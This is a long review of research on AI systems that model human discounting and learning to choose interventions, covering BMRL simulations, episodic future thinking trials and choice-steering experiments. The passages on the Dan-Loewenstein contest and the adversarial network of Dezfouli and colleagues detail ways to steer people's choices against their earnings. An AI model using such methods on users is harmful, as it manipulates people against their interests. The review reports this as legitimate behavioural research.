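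Moore and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low γ rules out missed interventions, that a higher γ causes fewer needless ones, and that γ_safe therefore improves on exp(−k). The first result also requires the AI to assume that its message will have the greatest possible effect, raising γ to 1. Otherwise the AI might correctly infer that the person needs help but do nothing because it expects the message to fail.

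This assumption leads to messages that cannot work. In the first row of the table, the person will pursue the goal only if the message brings their k below 0.5. If it brings k down to 0.8, the goal is worth about 0.29 to them and they still take the distractor, but the AI sends the message anyway. By the formal definition this is a false positive, because an AI with the correct model would not have sent the message. But when Moore and colleagues derive how γ affects false positives, they count only messages to people who would have reached the goal without help.

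The proofs also assume that the outcome of every action is certain, that the person always takes the option they value more, and that effort carries no penalty. The last assumption is a large one for physical therapy, where effort is the main reason people skip their exercises. But the guarantee seems to hold when the penalty for effort is constant. An AI with γ_safe underrates later effort as well as the goal, but it underrates the goal by a larger proportion because the goal comes last. It therefore still errs towards expecting the person to choose the distractor.

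The approach also depends on knowing k, which the AI would have to estimate from something like a money questionnaire. In the worked case, any γ up to 0.63 is safe, so the AI could estimate k as low as about 0.59 when its true value is 1. When the distractor is one step away and the goal is two, any underestimate of k means that there are some distractors the AI would wrongly expect the person to resist.

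### Five thousand runs

Moore and colleagues then dropped most of these assumptions in simulations. They generated 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states and ran each five times, for 100 episodes per run. The simulated people had a k between 0.1 and 5, felt a burden at each step and occasionally picked the worse action. The AI had to learn from experience where each action led.

The AIs that used γ_safe or exp(−k) earned more than the one that modelled hyperbolic discounting, even though every simulated person discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic AI, which was given each person's true k, predicted more accurately how much people valued their options but missed more of the interventions they needed. When it was also given information about where each action led, it did as well as the oracle.

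The worked case suggests why. Suppose the distractor is worth 0.3 to the person and the goal is worth 0.25, so they take the distractor. Early on, the AI's map may wrongly place the goal three steps away instead of four. An AI with the correct hyperbolic model then calculates that the goal is worth 1/3 to the person, expects them to go for it and does nothing. An AI with γ_safe makes the same mistake about the distance but still intervenes, because its pessimistic model of the person puts the goal's value at only 0.25.

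A more accurate estimate of value helps the AI only if it changes which option the AI expects the person to choose. Fedus and colleagues found something similar in an artificial agent that chose between paths of different lengths and risks. With γ tuned to 0.975, the agent chose the right path, although it estimated the paths' values far less accurately than a hyperbolic agent did.

In an appendix, Moore and colleagues simulate people who always take the option they value more. With these simulated people, the hyperbolic AI did worse even when it knew where every action led, because small errors in the averaging were enough to reverse the order of two options. Using more values of γ in the average, up to 2,000, didn't close the gap with γ_safe when the AI had to learn the environment, and the method needed orders of magnitude more computing time.

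Two features of the experiment favoured the simpler AIs. First, the simpler AIs assumed that a message would have the greatest possible effect, whereas the hyperbolic AI used its true effect, which was often small. An AI with the wrong map is more likely to give up on a message when its model gives that message a small effect. Part of the simpler AIs' advantage may therefore come from this assumption rather than from exponential discounting. Testing a hyperbolic AI with the same assumption would have helped to separate the two. Second, Moore and colleagues began every episode in a state where the person needed an intervention, because the choice of AI would otherwise often make no difference. This favoured AIs inclined to intervene, since intervening was right at the start of every episode.

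An AI that always intervened never missed anyone, but its overall reward was low. It intervened needlessly at a rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for the AI using exp(−k) and less for the one using γ_safe. An AI whose γ was 0.2 above γ_safe missed more people and also earned less reward.

γ_safe had a larger advantage over exp(−k) for more short-sighted people. For the most far-sighted, exp(−k) did slightly better, but Moore and colleagues note that such people seldom need this kind of help.

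They also tested an AI that learned γ from behaviour, as in the 2024 experiments. It did worse than the AI with γ_safe, especially when the goal was only two or three steps away, but the difference shrank as the goal became more distant. The formula explains this. With k = 1 and a distractor one step away, the γ that best matches the person is 0.5 when the goal is two steps away, 0.63 at four steps and 0.77 at ten. A fixed value of 0.5 therefore becomes less accurate as the distance grows, and a course of therapy is much longer than ten steps. The comparison also favoured the AI with γ_safe, which had the person's true k, while the one that learned γ did not. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from γ_safe and adjusting it as data come in, which seems the better choice for long programmes.

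### How bad is a needless message?

All these rankings depend on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Moore and colleagues treat a missed intervention as more harmful, since the person then fails to reach their goal, while a needless message only annoys them. In the simulations, the AI received a reward of 1 if the person reached the goal and −1 if they chose the distractor. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.1 according to the main text, or 0.2 according to the appendix. Before this penalty, a message that changes the outcome raises the reward by 2, so sending one increases the AI's expected reward whenever the chance of changing the outcome is above 5 percent (or 10 percent with the larger penalty).

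This value judgement is plausible for someone who badly wants to recover, but less so for an app that people can delete. In the simulations, a needless message slightly reduces the AI's reward and has no effect on the person. A real patient who receives several pointless messages a week may start to ignore them, including those that would have helped, or may turn them off. Needless messages would then cause missed interventions later, and the AI that sends fewer of them might help more people.

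### Changing one's mind

The simulations also leave out preference reversal, like that of the person who bought a gym membership and then went home. The person in the worked case also reverses their preference when the distractor is worth 0.4. When the distractor is six steps away and the goal nine, they value the distractor at 0.4/6, or about 0.07, and the goal at 1/9, or about 0.11, so they intend to go for the goal. Five steps later, when the distractor is one step away, they take it instead.

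To include preference reversal, Moore and colleagues would need to simulate a person who replans over time. Schultheis and colleagues say the averaging method of Fedus and colleagues cannot capture such reversals, because its values and plans do not change with time.

That limitation measurably lowers the performance of artificial agents. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes an agent that keeps to a consistent plan by adjusting the weights in the average as time passes. It scored higher than the agent of Fedus and colleagues in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a mean improvement of roughly 40 percent. A model of a person should reproduce the person's inconsistency rather than correct it, but it would also have to keep track of time.

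Preference reversal makes another kind of help possible in BMRL. Five steps before the distractor, the person still wants the goal and might gladly *precommit*, for example by arranging to exercise with a friend. An AI with γ_safe would miss this opportunity. With a γ of 0.5, it calculates that the person values the distractor more than the goal even at that distance (0.0125 against 0.0039), so it finds no time when they would agree to precommit. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear whether an AI with an exponential model could plan such interventions at all. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) develops learning methods for artificial agents under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler form in which every future reward carries one extra fixed discount. Those agents keep to their original plan, whereas an app would need to know when a person will fail to do so.

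### What the simulated people take for granted

Simulations like these can rank AIs provided that real people resemble the simulated ones, which the simulations cannot test. Both sets of experiments keep BMRL's assumptions that people plan, do not learn from experience and never get used to messages. The researchers chose the ranges of burden, reward and discounting themselves rather than estimating them from patients. A different mix of people could change the size of the AI's advantage, or even which AI does best.

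The most important assumption in the simulations is that a message about the future always makes people more far-sighted, if only slightly, and that this affects their decision about whether to exercise. Nofshin and colleagues had each message raise γ by 0.3, and Moore and colleagues drew the reduction in k at random, from 0.09 up to the whole of the person's k. Only experiments with real people can show whether imagining the future has this effect on someone deciding whether to do their shoulder exercises.

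## Experiments on whether people's discounting can be changed

Moore and colleagues cite *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review by Scholten and colleagues, as evidence that an app can make someone more far-sighted. Psychologists have tried many methods, including two that are close to what BMRL's designers have in mind: asking people to imagine their future in detail, and rewording a choice to state the later consequences of both options.

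### Measuring discounting

Experiments usually measure discounting with choices about money. In an adjusting-amount task, the delayed sum stays fixed, say at 100 dollars in a year, and a computer raises or lowers the immediate sum until the person has no preference. Researchers repeat this at several delays and fit a hyperbolic curve to the answers to find the person's discount rate, k. In a faster task, the person chooses between half the sum now and all of it later, and the computer adjusts the delay over five choices. The person's k is 1 divided by the delay at which they have no preference.

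Because k varies widely between people, researchers usually report its logarithm. A fall of 0.7 in the natural logarithm means that k has roughly halved. Another measure, the area under the curve, doesn't assume that discounting is hyperbolic, and the two measures can give different results. In the first experiment of *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), recalling past events before choosing reduced people's discounting as measured by the area under the curve, but not as measured by k.

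### Episodic future thinking

Nofshin and colleagues suggest episodic future thinking as the exercise for raising γ. Epstein, Paluch and colleagues added it to a weight-loss programme for people with prediabetes (blood sugar that is raised but below the diabetic range) in *Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss* (2022).

1. Participants chose an event they were looking forward to at each of seven times, from one month to ten years ahead.
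2. They gave each event a label in the present tense, beginning with words such as "In about three months, I am".
3. They described the event in three or four sentences as if it were happening, including where they were, who was with them and how they felt. They also rated how vivid, enjoyable, exciting and important it was.
4. An app prompted them to log in, three times a day at first and once a day by the end. They picked an event, read their description and imagined the scene.
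5. They told the app which healthy decision they planned to make with the help of that scene.

The treatment group rewrote the two nearest events every four weeks. The control group received prompts on the same schedule but saw a blank page, then answered questions about a decision they had already made. Laboratory experiments run the procedure in a single session and often have the control group imagine events from the recent past.

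### Effects on choices about money

In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 48 articles, with 3,882 participants. On average, imagining the future made choices more far-sighted by 0.44 standard deviations, so the average person who did this was more patient than about two-thirds of the control group. The effect was 0.46 for choices about money and 0.39 for choices about health.

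Publication bias may account for some of this effect. Studies with less precise estimates tended to report larger effects, a common sign that small studies with null results stay unpublished. One correction, which fills in 13 presumed missing results, lowers the average effect to 0.30, while another leaves it at 0.43. The unpublished studies alone averaged 0.31, which did not differ significantly from zero or from the published average. Rösch and colleagues noted that nobody had yet run a large preregistered replication.

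Participants might also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed each study's purpose. The effect on discounting was 0.53 where guessing was hardest and 0.38 where it was easiest, so demand effects are unlikely to explain all of it.

A better test gives the control group equal reason to expect an improvement. Rung and Epstein (2020), in *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use*, designed a control task in which people think about health information instead of their own future. Among 254 online workers, those who imagined future events still discounted less. Brown, Bickel and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic future thinking in type 2 diabetes*, made the same comparison in adults with diabetes and obesity. Imagining the future again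 reduced discounting. They found no difference in discounting between people who thought about health information and people who were given no task.

The effect also appears when a phone delivers the exercise. *Perceptions and effectiveness of episodic future thinking* (2024) describes a 21-day trial with 208 people. The two groups that imagined future events, when combined, lowered their log k by 0.80 more than the control group. If the logarithm is natural, k fell by a little over half relative to the control group. The group that built personal goals into the imagined events did not, on its own, differ significantly from the control group.

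### Effects on behaviour

The results for health choices depend on who takes part. In groups prone to impulsive choices, such as people with obesity or a substance dependence, Rösch and colleagues found an effect of 0.57 on choices about food, smoking and alcohol. In other people the effect was 0.13 and not statistically significant, although such participants did become more patient about money (0.41). This may be partly because choices about calories or alcohol matter less to people who have no difficulty with them.

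Colton, Connors and colleagues (2024) also reached a favourable conclusion in *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice*, a meta-analysis of studies of people with higher weight. The review *It will be worth it, in the end* cites a study outside the laboratory, in which people who imagined the future consumed fewer calories in a food court. In *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, a narrative review without a pooled estimate of the effect, Chen, Wang and Fan (2026) conclude that the exercise can reduce both discounting and the use of drugs and alcohol.

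The longer trials are less encouraging. Epstein and colleagues assigned 64 people either to imagine the future or to do the control exercise, and those who imagined the future ended with lower discounting. Both groups lost weight, lowered their blood sugar and became more active, but neither improved significantly more than the other. *Episodic Future Thinking in a Fully Remote, Multi-Component Behavioral Intervention* reports a 24-week trial with 90 people who had type 2 diabetes. Discounting fell more in the group that imagined the future, but the exercise had no overall effect on weight or on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months.

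These null results do not rule out a useful effect, because a trial with 64 people would detect a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations only about a third of the time. The weight-loss programme was also effective without the extra exercise, so the exercise had less room to improve results. Among people in the remote trial who discounted steeply at the start, imagining the future lowered HbA1c more than the control did. If larger trials confirm this, it would support BMRL's approach of choosing interventions according to the person's parameters.

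Evidence on exercise is particularly thin. Epstein and colleagues had participants wear activity monitors and found no difference between the groups. In *Mindfulness-Informed Guided Imagery to Target Physical Activity*, a small pilot study, six of the eight people who listened to a recording about their future said that it strengthened their connection to their future self or their sense of the long-term benefits of activity. *Imagine for better diabetes management* (2024), a trial listed in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), targets both discounting and physical activity. Rösch and colleagues mention research in which merely fantasising about a good outcome made people less likely to work towards it. Picturing a return to tennis might therefore be counterproductive for someone who has to do daily shoulder exercises, unless they also plan for the obstacles.

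### How long the change lasts

BMRL's basic model assumes that γ returns to its old value after one step. Most laboratory experiments cannot test this, because people make their choices while imagining the future or just after. Epstein and colleagues measured discounting over six months, with and without reminders of the imagined events. The group that had practised imagining the future discounted less even without a reminder, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). If the result holds up, the effect of the practice does not fade as completely as the model assumes.

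The training continued until the end of the trial, so the result doesn't show how long the change would last once the prompts stopped. People may also come to respond less to the prompts, since participants in the remote trial used the exercise less as the weeks went by.

Discounting may also change for reasons unrelated to the app. *Stuck in Time* links a negative income shock to people giving less weight to both future and past money. A patient who loses their job during treatment might respond differently to a message that worked the month before. In simulations by Nofshin and colleagues, strong variation in γ removed the chainworld AI's advantage.

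### A chatbot as guide

Interviewers can help people produce vivid descriptions of future events, but they are expensive. Online questionnaires are cheaper but often produce descriptions that are too short or off topic. *AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking* (Ahmadi, Stuart and colleagues, 2025) presents EFTeacher, a chatbot meant to elicit vivid descriptions at low cost using OpenAI's language model GPT-4-Turbo. It explains what makes a good description, asks where the event takes place, who is there and how the person feels, then combines the answers into a short text. It asks for a revision if an answer is incomplete, and the user can request changes until they are satisfied.

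Ahmadi and colleagues invited 346 people by email, and 25 adults with obesity completed the single session. The participants filled in a standard usability questionnaire, rated each description for vividness, importance, excitement and how much they liked it, and answered open questions about the chatbot. The study had no control group and measured neither discounting nor later behaviour, so its results can help designers improve the chatbot but don't show whether talking to it makes people more patient.

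Later digital work has also concentrated on design. *Digital Episodic Future Thinking Intervention (Luminaut)* (2026) describes the development of a digital tool with its prospective users. In *What's in a cue?* (2025), Downey, Xu and colleagues used language-processing software to measure how the descriptions people write differ, for example in vividness and references to health. For BMRL, the most useful trial would randomly assign people to write descriptions with a chatbot, with a questionnaire or not at all, then record whether they did their exercises. A newer language model might write better descriptions, but it would need the same trial.

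### Spelling out the zeros

The second method takes almost no time. In 2008 Magen, Dweck and Gross compared two wordings of the same choice. The usual wording offers, for example, 5 dollars today or 50 dollars in two weeks. The explicit wording offers 5 dollars today and 0 dollars in two weeks, or 0 dollars today and 50 dollars in two weeks. The payments are identical, but people who see the zeros choose the later sum more often. Shin and colleagues' suggestion for raising γ has the same structure, since their app would state how both exercising and skipping exercise will affect the shoulder later.

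Other researchers have replicated the effect. *Stuck in Time* found it for future gains and losses, and even for imaginary gains and losses in the past. But the wording accounted for only 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the variation in discount rates. If the groups were equal in size, that corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is smaller than the average effect of imagining the future. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* also found the effect in a small brain-stimulation experiment.

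Scholten and colleagues counted 26 experiments that reworded rewards in this way or another, and 25 reduced discounting. Even if the effect is real, that many successes would be surprising unless nearly all the experiments were large, so some failures may have gone unpublished.

The zeros may not change γ. In a standard model of discounting, a payment of zero is worth zero at any delay, so mentioning it should make no difference. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* tested each zero separately. Among participants whose choices fitted a model based on trade-offs between time and money, mentioning the later zero increased patience more than mentioning the sooner one. The words "and 0 dollars in two weeks" seem to work mainly by reminding people that the quick option pays nothing later. People might stop noticing the words after a few days, or might need to see them again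 at every choice.

### A higher γ or a better goal?

For BMRL, an intervention that reliably changes choices about money must also change the γ that governs exercise. The measured values make this doubtful. At the start of the trial by Epstein and colleagues, the average log k was about −6. If this is a natural logarithm and the delays are in days, k was about 0.0025, and a reward six weeks away kept about 91 percent of its value. Someone who discounted recovery at this rate would have little reason to skip therapy out of impatience. Reducing log k by 0.80, as in the 21-day trial, would raise the share of value kept from 91 percent to about 96 percent.

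People differ widely, and for those one standard deviation more impatient than average, the same reward would be worth a third to a half of its full value. But the changes in discounting are far smaller than those in BMRL's simulations, where a message raised γ by 0.3. For the average person, a fall of 0.80 in log k increases the weight of a reward one day away by about 0.001. Even if each step lasted a year, the increase would be only about 0.19.

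People may discount effort and recovery more steeply than money, so a change on a money task might not carry over to exercise. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) gives one reason for caution. It found that when people traded length of life against quality of life, imagining the future did not significantly change how they weighed later years against earlier ones.

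The exercise might change the reward instead of γ. Moore and colleagues give the example of an app that reminds someone that physical therapy will let them return to a favourite sport. They treat the reminder as an intervention on discounting, but it could just as well make a healed shoulder seem more valuable.

The impatient person from the worked example has a γ of 0.5 and a goal reward of 10, and skips at s_2, three sessions from the goal. If a message gets them to exercise there, it might have raised either γ to 0.65 or the goal reward to 16.

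| Observation after the message | If γ rose to 0.65 | If the goal reward rose to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Three sessions from the goal | Exercises | Exercises |
| Four sessions from the goal | Skips | Skips |
| 6 units of money now or 10 one step later | Waits for the 10 | Takes the 6 |
| Effort of 1 now or 3 two steps later, with the same recovery date | Makes the effort now | Postpones it |
| Value of a healed shoulder available at once | 10 | 16 |

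The last three observations would separate the two explanations, but an attendance record would not. The choice about effort is especially useful because the recovery date is the same either way, so the size of the goal reward cancels out. At a γ of 0.5, the later effort feels like 0.75 today, so the person postpones it. At 0.65, it feels like about 1.27, so they would rather do the session today.

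For the choice about money, existing experiments favour a general change in discounting. Most participants imagined events unrelated to the sums on offer, and Rösch and colleagues still found an effect of 0.39 in those studies. *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018) found that the events did not need to fall at the same times as the payments for the effect to appear. This makes it less likely that people simply imagined spending the money at the event.

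Other results suggest that imagining future events changes the reward too. The effect on discounting was 0.71 when people imagined the delayed reward itself or the consequences of choosing it. It was 0.52 for pleasant events but only 0.18 for neutral ones, and unpleasant events had no significant effect, although few studies had tried them. If the exercise only lengthened people's horizons, imagining a neutral event should work about as well as imagining a pleasant one. Boucher, Skinner and Chan (2025), in *Narrative episodic future thinking reduces delay discounting and enhances goal salience*, report that the same exercise reduced discounting and made goals more salient, as one would expect if it affects both γ and the goal.

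There is stronger evidence that the explicit zeros did not change the reward. The wording in *Stuck in Time* also reduced the discounting of losses, and a more attractive goal would not make people more concerned about a later loss. But these choices were about money. An app could test this in a setting closer to physical therapy by sending its message on randomly chosen days and then letting users swap that day's session for a harder one later in the week.

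## Experiments that steer people's choices with a model of them

The trials of episodic future thinking gave everyone in the treatment group the same exercise. In BMRL, the AI uses a model of the person to choose the intervention. Several research groups have tested whether such a model helps, using games and simple choices that people can finish in one sitting. Some modelled how people learn from rewards, and others how people plan. BMRL assumes that people plan, but the experiments on learning have so far produced the clearest measurements.

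### A contest to bias a choice

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a contest to find out whether using mathematical models to influence people is more effective than using psychological rules of thumb. Participants choose between two options 100 times. After each choice they learn whether it earned a small reward, but not what the other option would have paid. The contestants decide in which rounds each option would pay. They try to get participants to choose a target option as often as possible, but must give each option exactly 25 rewards, so neither is better overall.

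There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance. Without a model, a contestant might rely on participants' first impressions, putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. A model lets the contestant simulate how people would respond and search for the placement that works best. Contestants could also submit a program that set each round's rewards based on the participant's earlier choices.

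Dan and Loewenstein first tried this on simulated people who follow Q-learning, the method used as a competing AI in BMRL's simulations. A person modelled this way keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The table shows how often these simulated people chose the target.

| How the designer placed the rewards | Fixed in advance | Adjusted every round |
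|---|---|---|
| First-impressions rule | 55% | – |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for a different model (CATIE) | 53% | 52% |

The right model did much better than the rule of thumb, and the wrong one did slightly worse. Adjusting the rewards every round helped only with the right model.

CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) is a model by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev that combines several tendencies, such as following a recent trend and repeating one's last choice. AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release on Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein's *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), reports that more than 3,000 people took part. The schedule based on CATIE biased their choices most, and did significantly better than schedules based on intuition alone or on Q-learning, which is the more widely used model.

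One entry did better still without using a mathematical model of the person. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a program based on a hunch that people are drawn to regularity. At first, the target option gives a reward every second time the participant chooses it, and later every third, fourth and fifth time. The pattern stops if the participant tries the other option and resumes only when they return to the target. The program places the other option's compulsory rewards where the participant is unlikely to find them, in rounds when they are about to collect a reward from the target or at the very end.

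The 262 people who faced this program chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, which is 1.16 standard deviations above an even split. The program's two versions beat the best fixed schedule by roughly five percentage points. This fits the press release if CATIE's victory was over other fixed schedules, which a 2023 preprint on the contest also studied. A program that reacts to each choice has an advantage over a fixed schedule, so the difference doesn't show that a hunch about patterns is better than CATIE. But the program also beat the other entries that reacted to people's choices.

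Following the pattern lowered participants' earnings. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly under this program found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6, about as many as they would have found by clicking at random. Each reward was worth one cent, so the typical loss was around three cents. People may be harder to steer when they have more to lose. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues caution that the effect may shrink outside the laboratory, but they also think a better-tuned program could produce a larger one.

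### A neural network that stands in for people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same task in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, but they modelled how people learn by training a neural network on data rather than by writing down a theory.

1. They trained a recurrent neural network, a type that carries information forward from earlier inputs, on the choices of 484 people from Dan and Loewenstein's work. It learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
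2. A reinforcement-learning program, which they call the adversary, practised on this network. It decided where to place the rewards and was itself rewarded whenever the network chose the target. Practising on people would have taken far too long.
3. The adversary then set the rewards for 157 new participants. The network followed each participant's choices, and the adversary used the network's internal state as a summary of what that person had learned so far.

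The new participants chose the target 70 percent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with an even split, so the result shows that the adversary steered people, but not that it outperformed a simpler method. The pattern-based program achieved almost the same percentage under the same constraint, with different participants and no training data.

The adversary had reached 76.4 percent against the network itself. The researchers suggest that the gap may have arisen because the people who supplied the training data differed from those in the test. Another possible cause is that the network had learned from people facing ordinary rewards but had to predict responses to the adversary's odd sequences. BMRL has a similar weakness, since an app would fit its model to a person's behaviour before sending most of its messages and then use the model to predict their effects.

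The method also worked on a simulated Q-learner, which chose the target 73.4 percent of the time even though the adversary wasn't told what kind of learner it faced. Dezfouli and colleagues report success with people in two further tasks, one on holding back a response and one on social exchange. For the social exchange task, they built one adversary to exploit its partner and another to bring about a fair outcome, changing only the reward.

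### Steering someone who already knows the task

In all of these experiments, the designer profits from what participants haven't found out. Suppose a person estimates each option's value by Q-learning, with the rule

new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (reward − old estimate)

and both estimates start at 0. The first choice of the target pays 1, which raises its estimate to 0.3. The first choice of the other option pays nothing, so its estimate stays at 0 and the person goes back to the target. The designer can now put rewards on the other option in rounds when the person is choosing the target. The person never sees these rewards, and the estimate remains at 0 however many there are. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary discovered this trick by itself, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had built it into their program by hand.

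This way of steering choices would not work on the person in BMRL, who knows their own MDP. Under the first-impressions rule, they would choose the target for the first 25 rounds and the other option for the last 25, and collect all 50 rewards. In the 50 rounds between, neither option gives a reward, so they have no reason to prefer either.

Success in steering learners therefore does not support BMRL's account of why interventions work, and may even count against it as a description of patients. If the order of good and bad experiences can sway people, then an app could influence someone by making the first few sessions of therapy easy, an effect that a planning model would not predict. BMRL's eleven parameters also leave out the liking for regularity, which Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that current reinforcement-learning models cannot account for either.

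A more general finding does carry over, namely that an AI can fit a model to people's behaviour, choose interventions by simulating the model, and shift the behaviour of people it has never met. The contest also measures how much the choice of model matters with real people, which BMRL's simulations could only estimate with invented ones.

### Incentives for people who plan badly

Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, come much closer to BMRL. They extend policy teaching, earlier work in which parents offer a child rewards for coming home, to people who plan imperfectly. A *principal*, such as a website or an assistive AI, shares an MDP with a person but has its own reward function. The principal cannot act in the MDP, but it can change the MDP, within a budget, so that the person's choices serve the principal better.

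Yu and Ho describe a person by a function d(t), the weight the person gives to a reward t steps away. The function can be exponential or hyperbolic, or it can drop to zero after a certain number of steps to represent someone who cannot look further ahead. The model also distinguishes what the person now expects to do later from what they will do when the time comes, so it can represent someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising. Moore and colleagues left out this kind of reversal when they simulated hyperbolic discounters.

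The principal can either alter the person's rewards before they start or offer a payment at the moment of choice, which Yu and Ho call an *action nudge*. Such a payment doesn't change the person's view of any later step, so the smallest payment that works is the difference in value between the action the person would have taken and the one the principal wants.

For the impatient person in the worked example (γ = 0.5, goal reward 10), exercising is worth −0.50 three sessions from the goal and giving up is worth 0.09, so an action nudge would have to be worth at least 0.59. In BMRL, reducing the burden by about 0.34 is enough, because the modelled person expects the lower burden to last for all three sessions. An app designed on BMRL's assumption would therefore offer too little to someone who understood that the badge was for today only. An experiment could settle which assumption is right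 by offering people incentives between these two values, but I know of no reason to expect the same answer for money as for badges.

Finding the best use of the budget is NP-hard with either tool. For payments at the moment of choice, Yu and Ho get round this by first calculating the payment needed for every possible change of action. They then let the principal randomise between actions and keep to its budget on average, which gives a linear programme that standard software can solve. For changes made in advance, they replace the person's definite choices with probabilities, so that an algorithm can improve the rewards in small steps.

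They also prove that a principal who mistakes a short-sighted person for a standard planner can end up with almost none of the reward that the correct model would have brought. Suppose the principal spends its whole budget on a bonus for the last session of a course. A standard planner would work towards the bonus, but someone who considers only today's reward would never start. Small payments along the way might have kept that person going to the end. Methods for redesigning an environment to reveal a person's goal have run the same risk. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) notes that these methods have usually assumed optimal or nearly optimal behaviour.

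Yu and Ho tested their algorithms in 1,000 simulated grids and then with 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They report that the redesigned environments influenced people's decisions and improved the total payoff. This experiment is the closest here to BMRL's method, because it models a planner with realistic discounting. But the principal changed rewards, not discounting, and almost any model of people predicts that they will respond to rewards.

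Incentives can also have the same effect as a higher discount factor. Lieder and colleagues (2019) used incentives computed from an MDP to offset people's short-sightedness. The calculation uses potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing a planner's behaviour. Each action earns points equal to the discounted value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the present state.

On the chain from the worked example, with values calculated at a γ of 0.8, being three sessions from the goal is worth 2.68 and being two sessions away is worth 4.60. Exercising therefore earns 0.8 × 4.60 − 2.68 = 1.00 points, which cancels the burden of −1. Skipping loses about 0.67 points, because the person stays where they are or quits. Someone who looks only at today's total now compares 0 with −0.67, and exercises. The designer has to know the burden and the value of recovery, but doesn't have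 to know or change this person's own discount factor. A point also has to be worth as much to the person as one unit of effort.

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths's work on optimal nudging deals with a different limitation, the effort of gathering and weighing information before a choice. BMRL instead assumes that the person solves the whole decision problem at every step without effort.

All such calculations depend on an accurate description of the task, which usually comes from people with biases. In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models*, Kemtur, Jain and colleagues modelled these biases, inferred which environments could have produced a biased description, and looked for strategies that would do well on average across those environments. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Robust Strategy Discovery* reports that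 a computer tutor built this way significantly improved people's decisions when the description was so biased that conventional tutors no longer helped.

BMRL could borrow this idea by having the AI average over several plausible sets of parameters. Nofshin and colleagues' AI planned with only the best-fitting set, and averaging would make it more cautious. If it were unsure whether someone three sessions from the goal was impatient or lukewarm about recovery, it would halve the burden, which works in both cases.

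### Choosing a move the player can follow up

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that can replace a limited number of a chess player's moves. The move a strong chess engine recommends may not be the best replacement, because the engine evaluates moves as if perfect play will follow. The player has to continue alone and may not know how to follow up a brilliant move.

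The researchers trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games. Given a position and a player's rating, it predicts which move the player will make and how the game is likely to end. The benefit of replacing a move is then

Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

where V_H(s) is the player's expected result from position s without help, and Q_H(s, a) is the expected result if the assistant plays move a and the player carries on as usual. Suppose a player can expect to score 0.5 from some position, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After the engine's move they would often go wrong and score 0.4 on average, while a simpler move would lead to 0.6. The engine's advice would cost this player 0.1, and the simpler move would gain them 0.1.

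If the assistant may step in only once, the best choice is the position and move with the largest Δ. With more interventions, the formula is only approximate because it doesn't account for later help. In simulations, it still beat the alternatives when the assistant could replace up to half of the moves.

Twenty people then played 600 games, and each person tried the different kinds of help. The value-aware assistant significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and it did as well as the engine for high-skill players. This fits the theory, since strong players can better follow up the engine's moves. Twenty players are too few to show much about how the benefit varies from person to person.

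BMRL's AI plans in the same way. The impatient person on the chain exercises unaided only in the last two sessions before the goal. If the AI could intervene only once, prompting a session four steps from the goal would not lead to recovery, because the person would stop at the next step. The same prompt three steps from the goal would. An assistant that assumed the person would always follow through would rate the two prompts as equally useful.

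Assuming perfect follow-through sometimes works. Narayanan and colleagues mention that Bastani and colleagues improved people's performance in the cooking game Overcooked by intervening where human and optimal play differed most. The chess assistant had an easier job than a health app in one respect, because it made the move itself, whereas BMRL's AI has to get the person to act. The network copies what players do without representing why, so it could not predict how they would play if they became more patient.

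### Fewer options and tailored advice

The experiment in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) steered people's choices without using a model of them. Participants played a game in which they had to contain a wildfire spreading across a grid. An AI scored each burning tile, and the system let the player choose only among tiles whose scores were close enough to the best.

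The player may choose any tile whose score is within ε of the highest, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If four tiles score 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, an ε of 0.2 lets the player choose between the first two. When ε is 1, the player may choose any tile, and when it is near 0, the AI in effect decides alone. The system also adds a small random boost to the lower scores so that average results change smoothly with ε. To find the best ε, an algorithm tries values across the whole range, discards the regions that do poorly and searches the rest more finely.

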